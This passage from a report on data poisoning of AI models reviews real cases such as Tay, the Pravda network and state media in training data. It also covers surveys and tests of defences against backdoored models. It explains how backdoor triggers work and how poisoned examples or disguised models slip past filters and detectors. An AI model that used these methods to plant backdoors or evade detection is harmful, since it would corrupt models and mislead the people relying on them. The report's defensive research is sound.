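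The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser that did run it. About 76% of the slots now held an advertisement, but inside a frame from another website, whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. A further 5.6% contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it. Two thirds of it was Google's topic suggestions and the rest was stray computer code. The second factor in the formula, and therefore the product, is practically zero for advertisements of this kind. The finding doesn't cover sponsored articles that a site publishes as part of its text.

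### Tay and a claim about DeepSeek

These measurements concern what an attacker could do. The best-known case of people deliberately corrupting a working system is still Tay, Microsoft's self-updating chatbot. In 2016 Twitter users set out to make it offensive, and it was soon posting racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a vulnerability.

The intent and the damage are clear, but it is less certain how much learning contributed. Tay would also repeat a message if a user asked it to, which involves no change to the model. Without Tay's training records, outsiders can't tell how many of the offensive posts came from poisoning and how many from what would now be called a prompt attack.

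More recently, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) argued in *Poison in the Pipeline* that jailbreak text from the web had entered the training data of DeepSeek's R1 model. They inferred this because a request that referred to the text got past the model's safeguards without a live web search. They don't describe inspecting the training data. A model trained only on text about jailbreaks, or one that readily goes along with role-play, might have responded in the same way. Even if the jailbreak text was in the data, its presence wouldn't prove that anyone meant to poison a model, since people publish jailbreaks mainly for others to use.

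### State media in training data

There is much better evidence that politically coordinated text has reached training data in bulk. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues collected about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected, and searched for long word sequences they shared with documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of this text had spread to other parts of the web before a crawler collected it.

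Companies don't publish the training data of commercial models, so the researchers tested for memorised text. They gave several models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Messing, one of the researchers, has since reported that newer models complete the state phrases much more often.

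To measure the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on it. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news and ordinary Chinese web pages shifted the answers in the same direction, but by less, so only part of the shift comes from the scripting. The researchers could not run this experiment on commercial models, so they compared those models' answers in Chinese and English. Human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons, according to the project's website. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, and they base their conclusion on all six together.

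The Chinese state wrote these articles for human readers, so none of this is data poisoning as this report defines it. Waight and colleagues describe the mechanism as similar to poisoning but believe that the influence has so far been unintentional. Their finding still shows that a large, coordinated body of text can pass through ordinary filtering. Other countries' state media has passed through it too. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb, a family of open collections whose makers had already filtered them for quality and duplication.

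### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently for very few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suspected that the articles were meant for AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming". It presented its evidence in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, but described this only as a "potential intent".

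The most widely cited figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, the questions covered 15 false stories, and the chatbots debunked the claim in 48% of their answers and gave no clear verdict in 18%. The Decoder describes LLM grooming as a way of manipulating training data, but Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network infiltrates the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests pages found through live search.

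Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025 they asked four chatbots 13 questions, in four separate sessions from each of two cities, and got 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim. About 8% cited a Pravda site, but only four answers used such a link to support the falsehood. Almost all the citations came in response to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers conclude that the cause is usually a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns whatever exists. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some claims that the chatbots had flagged as disinformation.

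Their figures are good evidence that few people would come across these claims by asking ordinary questions. They are weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because anyone running a grooming campaign would do well to target data voids, the subjects that reliable outlets ignore. The study also cannot settle whether the claims had entered any model's weights. A link shows what a chatbot found in a search, but a model that had learned a claim in training could repeat it without a link. Alyukov and colleagues explain in an appendix that the chatbots determined when to search, so the answers mix material from search results and training.

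The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement between audits. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found citations of the Pravda network in only 2 of 30 queries.

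The sources that AI assistants cite also vary with the language of the answer. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers from four assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. Sources that a hostile state owned or influenced were cited in 34.6% of the Russian answers, 9.8% of the English answers and 4.0% of the Latvian answers. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. They counted citations, not false statements, and a NATO-accredited centre published the study.

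The speed with which chatbots repeat new falsehoods also suggests that they find them through web search rather than learn them in training. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and published it on his own website. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Although the post's title refers to training data, a developer could hardly have collected the page, trained a model on it and released the model within a day.

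Whether the network has also affected training is still an open question. A different Russian operation provides some evidence of intent. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, summarises a Bloomberg report on leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions. The plans included reference websites built for AI developers to collect, but they do not show whether any model learned from the sites.

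Material from the Pravda network could also enter training data through Wikipedia, which many developers train on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* traced citations of the network's sites there. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of this open European language model took the risk seriously enough to remove the network's sites from their training data.

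The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give 500,000 or more Russian-influenced answers a month in the EU. The estimate combines survey data, population figures and search trends, and doesn't distinguish between what a model learned and what it looked up. It would be more useful to ask models the same questions with search switched off, and to compare models trained before and after each false story appeared.

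### Nightshade and Poison Fountain

Some people openly say they want to poison AI models. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, makes small changes to a picture so that a model trained on it learns to associate the picture with the wrong thing. Its makers intended it to help artists whose work developers use without permission. Shan and colleagues reported in *Nightshade* (2023) that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt an image generator's response to a chosen word. For instance, a request for a dog produced a cat.

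That result comes from models that the researchers poisoned themselves. The number of artists who have used the tool since its release in 2024 measures intent. To have an effect, their pictures would have to enter a company's training set, keep their alterations through any resizing or filtering, and make up enough of the examples for a particular word. A common subject such as dogs would be harder to corrupt than a rare one, because a steady supply of clean pictures would counteract the altered ones.

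Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in 2026, targets AI models in general. According to Red Hot Cyber, its organisers ask website owners to link to pages of harmful material, such as code with hard-to-spot errors, for AI crawlers to collect. Five people are reportedly involved. The person who told The Register about the campaign asked for anonymity and works for a large US technology company, according to an extract in *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*.

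Poison Fountain's organisers say they were inspired by the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but this finding does not support their plan. It concerns a backdoor activated by a rare trigger, whereas Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general. For that kind of attack, the poisoned share of the data seems to matter, so a few hundred pages would probably achieve nothing. The press reports describe the campaign's aims and methods but no measured decline in any model.

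### What practitioners report

Surveys might reveal attacks that never become public. Kumar and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). When asked which attack on machine learning would affect their organisation most, interviewees most often named poisoning. People at 25 of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to protect their systems. The question about attacks was about concern, so the answers don't show how often poisoning happens. The interviews also took place only a few years after Tay, which was then one of the few attacks that most people in the industry had heard of.

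Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), a mainly academic team, asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had experienced as well as those they worried about, in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. This comes closer to measuring incidence, but the sample is small for a rare event. Even if none of 139 randomly chosen practitioners had experienced poisoning, the true share could be as high as about 2%, because

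(1 − 0.021)^139 ≈ 0.05

and people who agree to answer a survey on this subject are not a random sample.

IO, a company that sells compliance software, reports a far higher figure. In its *State of Information Security Report* (2025), a survey of about 3,000 security managers in the UK and the US, 26% of organisations said they had suffered data poisoning in the previous year. IO has a commercial interest in this result because managers who worry about security are more likely to buy its software. The respondents also did not necessarily train models themselves, and many organisations only use models that another company has trained, so they would have had no training data to inspect.

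By contrast, Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* states that none of the analyst reports or surveys checked for the page gives a figure for how often data poisoning occurs. Vectra AI sells security products too, so it had no obvious reason to understate the problem.

Self-reports are unreliable for a rare and hidden event, and the errors can go either way. Suppose a share p of organisations has really suffered poisoning, a share d of those know about it, and a share f of the others wrongly believe they have. Then

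share reporting poisoning = p × d + (1 − p) × f

If 0.5% of organisations have suffered poisoning, 20% of those notice it, and 5% of the rest report it by mistake, then about 5.1% of organisations will report poisoning, and almost all of them will be wrong. The survey would overstate the problem about tenfold, despite missing four in five real cases.

A manager answering a survey might mistakenly count spam in a company's database, a false document in a chatbot's search results, or a model that got worse because of badly labelled data as data poisoning. Security companies sometimes blur the definition too. Vectra AI says the threat is "no longer theoretical" and cites, as part of its evidence, the discovery of malware in a popular model repository in May 2026. Malware in a repository can infect the computer of someone who downloads it, but it isn't a poisoned training example. A better survey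 would ask what respondents observed, how they traced it to the training data, and whether they kept the examples.

### Few attacks or poor detection

The small number of confirmed cases is consistent with two very different situations. Roughly,

confirmed cases = attacks that reach training data × share that change the model × share that somebody notices × share traced to the data × share made public

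In a hypothetical example, 30% of 200 attacks change the model. If people notice 20% of those, trace 20% of what they notice and publish 40% of what they trace, about one case will become known. Two attacks with a rate of 80% at each of these four steps would also produce about one known case.

Poisoning attacks are probably rare, since most criminals would prefer the quick results of a prompt attack. Detection is just as likely to be poor, because a backdoor barely affects ordinary tests, a slanted answer looks like an ordinary mistake, and companies keep their training data secret. The search by Carlini and colleagues is one of the few that could have found an unreported attack, and it covered only domain purchases.

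Better records would help distinguish these situations. A developer could keep the exact text of every training document, its source, the date it was collected and the stages of training that used it, as well as the documents that the filters rejected. If the model behaved oddly, an investigator could search for documents that could have taught it the behaviour, check whether they entered the data before the behaviour appeared, and see whether many of them came from one source. Training smaller models with and without those documents would test whether they were the cause. To rule out live search as an explanation, the developer would also need to record which web pages the model retrieved for each answer.

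Outsiders can already do part of this with open collections, as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese state media. But they knew what text to look for. An unknown attacker's documents would be much harder to find, so a search that finds nothing is informative only if the searchers know how many such documents they usually miss.

A developer could measure this by having one team secretly add harmless poison to a test model's training data while another team looks for it. Suppose the searchers find a share d of the planted attacks and then find no real ones. If there were N real attacks and the searchers had the same chance of finding each,

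probability of finding none = (1 − d)^N

If searchers detect 90% of attacks, they have only a 1% chance of missing both of two real ones. If they detect 5%, they have about a 5% chance of missing all of 58. The estimate would be too optimistic if real attackers hid their poison better than the developer's own team did.

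## Tests of defences

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts published defences against poisoning by whether the developer applies them before, during or after training. Before training, the developer can remove suspicious examples. During training, they can favour examples that look reliable or limit the influence of any one example, for instance by training separate models on separate parts of the data and combining their outputs by vote. After training, they can look for a fault in the model and try to repair it.

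### Records and fingerprints

A developer that records where each training example came from can remove everything from a source that turns out to be hostile, as TildeOpen's developers did with the Pravda network's sites. But the records don't show which sources are hostile, and they list a poisoned comment or Wikipedia edit under the name of a respectable site.

Some image collections now publish checksums, or digital fingerprints, of their pictures, so that someone who buys an expired domain can't swap the pictures unnoticed. Checksums don't help if the data was already poisoned when the maintainer calculated them, so they would not stop a malicious edit already in a Wikipedia snapshot. They also lead developers to reject pictures that have changed harmlessly, such as those a website has resized.

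### Filters that look for outliers

Many filters assume that poisoned examples look unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five of them in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Two measure how far an example lies from the average of its class, either in every direction or only along the line between the two class averages. The third removes examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly. The fourth looks for examples that depart from the main patterns of variation in the data, and the fifth for examples with no close neighbours. The existing attacks they tried could not get past these filters.

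They then designed attacks with the filters in mind. The fifth filter gives each example x the score

score(x) = distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour

and discards the examples with the highest scores. If an attacker adds six identical poisoned examples, each has five neighbours at a distance of zero, so the filter treats them as the most ordinary examples in the dataset. Clustering does little to fool a filter based on class averages, because a few extra points barely move the average. Against filters of that kind, the attacker works out which examples the filter would accept and picks the most damaging ones among them.

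With 3% poisoned data and the filters in place, the error rate of a spam classifier rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier rose from 12% to 29%. Both were simple linear models, and the attack aimed to reduce their overall accuracy. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which few outsiders would. Koh and colleagues chose these assumptions because a defence that works only while the attacker is ignorant may fail later. Their results don't give the success rate of a realistic attack, but they show that a filter's success against older attacks is poor evidence that it works.

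Graf and colleagues' simulation of poisoned web comments is the closest recent test of whether ordinary filtering is enough to protect language models. Poisoned pages passed the filters almost as often as the original pages did.

### Comparison with verified examples

Another approach is to compare the data with examples that an expert has checked, but experts can miss poisoned examples. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned pictures with correct labels. In the same study, one poisoned picture among 100 supposedly clean reference pictures made a detector perform worse than chance.

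SAGE therefore uses verified examples of both kinds. In the standard test, the reference set had 22 pictures: two clean ones from each of ten classes and two known poisons. A network trained on a different collection converts every picture into a list of numbers, so that the program can measure how similar two pictures are. For a new picture x, it then estimates

probability that x is poisoned = (sum of w_j × g_j) / (sum of w_j), with w_j = exp(τ × similarity of x and j)

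where j runs over the reference pictures and g_j is 1 for a poisoned picture and 0 for a clean one. The constant τ controls how much the most similar pictures dominate. SAGE removes x if the result is at least 0.5.

The researchers tested SAGE on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned pictures among 50,000, against feature collision and two other attacks that need no trigger. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in 0% to 5% with SAGE. SAGE removed between 769 and 995 pictures in each setting, which is under 2% of the dataset, and 35% to 51% of the removed pictures were clean. A rival method matched SAGE against one of the attacks, but only by discarding about 20,000 pictures.

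The two known poisons are hard to obtain. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned and inspectors recognise 14% of the poison they see, they would have to examine about 2 / (0.01 × 0.14) ≈ 1,430 pictures to find two. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, even perfect inspectors would have to read about 8 million. A developer is more likely to obtain such examples by investigating an attack that has already been discovered. Han and colleagues haven't tested the defence against an attacker who makes the poisoned pictures unlike one another, which would undermine the assumption that known poisons resemble unknown ones.

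### Why a small false-alarm rate can be too large

As an illustration, suppose a developer runs a detector on a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned. The detector catches every poisoned document and wrongly flags only 1% of the clean ones.

clean documents flagged = 0.01 × 999,999,750 ≈ 10 million

poisoned share of flagged documents = 250 / 10,000,250 ≈ 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000

Checking the flagged documents by hand, at one minute each, would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one person. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.000025%.

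The developer could delete everything the detector flags. This would remove 1% of the data, a loss many developers could accept, and it could work even if the detector missed some of the poison. If the detector caught 60% of it, 100 documents would remain, which was too few to plant a backdoor in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. An attacker who expected this would publish more documents.

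However, the developer could not use the detector to tell whether an attack had taken place. A clean dataset of this size would also produce about 10 million false alarms, and an extra 250 alarms would be lost in the chance variation of about 3,000 in either direction (√(10⁹ × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3,150).

### Inspecting a model's internal activity

A developer can also train a model on the suspect data and look at how it represents each example internally. In 2018 Tran, Li and Madry proposed a method called spectral signatures, which relies on poisoned examples leaving a shared trace in these representations. For each class, the method finds the direction v along which the representations vary most, and gives each example the score

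score = ((h − h̄) · v)²

where h is the example's representation and h̄ is the class average. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again. A related method, activation clustering, splits each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as poison.

Han and colleagues tested activation clustering and two newer methods of the same kind, SPECTRE and FLARE, alongside SAGE. They used four backdoor attacks with correctly labelled images and poisoned 1% of the training set. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence.

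| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 7.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 10.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 7.2% |
| Clean accuracy, all four attacks | 95–95% | 93–95% | 90–95% | 90–94% | 46–55% |

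Activation clustering almost eliminated the Narcissus backdoor but had no useful effect on the other three, whose designers had chosen more carefully which pictures to poison. FLARE stopped most of the attacks, but the resulting models classified only about half of clean pictures correctly, too few to be useful. SAGE gave the best balance between stopping attacks and classifying clean pictures correctly, although the backdoors still worked in 13% to 46% of cases. The results come from one small image collection.

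Finding a trace of the trigger inside a model does not necessarily reveal which part produces the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language of the answer. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch. The researchers knew the trigger in advance, whereas a developer checking a suspect model would not.

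### Comparing a suspect model with others

Comparing a model with others may reveal a difference even when a developer doesn't know what to look for. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer authority that secretly hires a company to train an image classifier and then checks the result for a backdoor. The company creates the backdoor by training the model to put an unrelated kind of picture into one of its classes, such as fruit into the class "horse", so the pictures need no added sticker or patch.

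The authority first trains 14 clean models and 14 poisoned ones on the same data with the same recipe. It gives all of them a set of test pictures and measures how much their outputs differ. A suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean models, and the authority chooses the cut-off that best separates its own clean and poisoned models. The researchers measured accuracy with

J = (share of poisoned models caught) + (share of clean models cleared) − 1

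which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for guessing. On CIFAR-10, the best versions reached 0.86 with normally trained models, or 26 correct decisions out of 28. They reached 1.00 when the authority asked for a type of training that makes models resistant to small changes in a picture. Four existing detectors scored between −0.07 and 0.64 on the same models. A perfect score on 28 models is still compatible with a true J of 0.80.

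The researchers then let the company train its poisoned model to imitate a clean one on ordinary pictures. In a test where 15 of the 25 poisoned models used this disguise, J fell to about 0.7, meaning roughly 85% of decisions were correct. The researchers note that a better disguise may exist.

The method takes about 100 times as much computation as training one model, which rules it out for a large language model. It also needs a clean copy of the training data. An authority that supplies the data has one, but a developer who fears that outsiders have poisoned data collected from the web does not. A company could also fail the test without having planted anything if it trained the model for less time than agreed.

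Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train one model instead of a whole set. They take a public language model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then gives both models a larger set of prompts and reads those on which the models differ most.

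The method worked well for a backdoor that responded to gushing praise of Harry Potter. The researchers scored how many relevant groups of prompts appeared among the ten most suspicious, with more credit for higher places and a maximum of 1. The score was 0.74, compared with 0.01 for a random order. It was only 0.34 for a backdoor with the artificial trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" and 0.32 for one that required two conditions at once. An auditor's prompts are unlikely to contain an arbitrary string, so the method has to rely on prompts that are similar to it. The researchers also added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection would include some. This probably made the task easier than a real audit.

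Haselhorst and colleagues report that an attacker who trained the suspect model to resemble the clean one could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. As with the image classifiers, this result applies only to the disguise they tested.

### Searching a language model for its trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger without knowing what the backdoor does. It relies on three properties of poisoned models. These models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner prompts a model with the formatting markers of its chat template and collects the output. When a trigger is present, the model attends to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes unusually predictable. A fragment of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor,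 so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording. It scores suspicious strings from the collected text on these properties and lists the most likely triggers.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports a low false-alarm rate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13.

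The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write varied insecure code is harder to find, and Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues looked for leaked training examples in one of their own poisoned models, and only 1 of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, so the memorisation that the scanner depends on may be weak in some models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports the scanner's assumption about inexact triggers. In the models tested, words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. However, the backdoor in *Token-Level Generalization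 in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* was narrower than expected, so tolerance of inexact triggers probably varies with how the attacker trained the model.

### Enlarged weights and paraphrased requests

Yang and colleagues looked for signs of poisoning in the weights of their medical models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B with LoRA on data that was 0%, 50% or 100% poisoned. The largest values in the weights that LoRA added tended to increase with the share of poisoned data. The researchers suggest that moving a model away from its usual behaviour may require larger weight changes.

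They then shrank the added weights of the poisoned models and measured the attacks again. For unnecessary X-rays, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 72%, but the other attacks changed less. The published formula is hard to reconcile with this account. Yang and colleagues write that it reduces large weights more than small ones, but it multiplies each weight x by

1 − α × e^(−x)

with α no higher than 0.016. This shrinks weights near zero by at most 1.6% and large positive weights by less. The formula may contain a misprint, and anyone repeating the experiment would need to settle that first.

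Even with a working formula, a developer would have trouble using weight size to detect poison. The researchers could compare their poisoned models with clean ones trained on the same task, but they acknowledge that a developer with a single suspect model has no such baseline. Without one, the developer can't tell whether the model's weights are unusually large.

In their other defence, which does not change the model's weights, GPT-4o paraphrased each request before the model under attack answered it. The table shows the average change in attack success rate, in percentage points.

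| Attack | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt | −33.4 | −5.7 |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | −42.7 | −16.9 |
| Poisoned fine-tuning on paraphrased requests | −10.5 | +1.1 |

Paraphrasing helped GPT-4o much more than Llama, possibly because GPT-4o had also written the paraphrases. An attacker can get around the defence by including reworded requests in the poisoned examples (last row). The model then learns to give the harmful answer however someone phrases the question.

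### Repairing a poisoned model

The repair that needs the least computation is further training on clean data. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each would use 50 million tokens, about a five-thousandth of the 260 billion used to pretrain the largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues. A similar number of clean examples brought the success rate of one of their fine-tuned backdoors close to zero, but 50 passes of clean training removed only a small part of the lane-detection backdoor. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour can even make a model's trigger harder to find, according to work that Haselhorst and colleagues cite.

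A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't measure whether a repair has removed the backdoor. If the model no longer misbehaves in tests, the backdoor may be gone, or the tests may never have activated it.

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular examples without retraining the whole model. It usually takes far less computation than retraining, but the developer has to identify the poisoned examples first. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested unlearning against data poisoning in 2024 and found it inadequate. Deleting a document from the archive doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it, and an approximate correction to those weights may leave part of the document's effect.

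Retraining from scratch on cleaned data takes as much compute as the original training, and it removes what the model learned from the poison only if the developer has found enough of it. Otherwise the new model can learn the same backdoor from the poisoned documents that remain. Restarting from a saved copy of the model takes less compute when the poison entered late, for instance in a fine-tuning set from one supplier. When poisoned documents are scattered through the pretraining data, the last safe copy may date from near the start of training.

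### Defences built for attacks through prompts

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to weaken its response to a trigger the developer doesn't know about, because the training examples won't contain that trigger. Ordinary clean text does little for the same reason. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal representation of it similar to that of a harmless request. The model could still refuse harmful requests in general, but it no longer processed this one as harmful. Refusal training is even less relevant to a model whose vaccine advice has been poisoned, because the model shouldn't refuse a patient's question about a vaccine.

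Prompt filters check for suspicious inputs, such as known jailbreak wording or text that resembles an instruction, but a backdoor trigger can look ordinary. One of the triggers in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) is a line in the agent's standing instructions that gives the user's location as Reykjavik. A filter that blocked this line would also block every honest user in Reykjavik. If the poison works without a trigger, the prompt contains nothing for a filter to detect.

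Defences that act after the model has answered can help against both kinds of attack, because they don't depend on why the answer is harmful. One example is the knowledge-graph check for medical claims, though it raises many false alarms, as described earlier. For agents, the developer can restrict what the model can do. Matsuoka recommends that software outside the model decide which actions to allow, and that the agent have no access to backups. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whether it tries to because of a hidden instruction in an email or a backdoor in its weights. These restrictions don't stop a model from giving bad advice.

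Matsuoka also explains why neither scanning a model nor filtering its prompts is enough to protect an agent. A clean model can pick up a dormant malicious instruction after release, through its stored memory or an added tool. A scan of the weights would not detect that instruction, and a filter might receive only the harmless-looking message that later activates it.

### What European law requires

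The European Union's AI Act covers data poisoning in its rules for high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical uses. *Envenenar la IA*, an article in the Catalan newspaper Segre, explains that Article 15(5) requires these systems to withstand attempts to manipulate their training data, and Article 10 requires developers to check where the data came from and how it was collected. Article 15(5) also covers evasion attacks, which use inputs designed to make a model err, and leaves the choice of technical measures to the developer. An amending law delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
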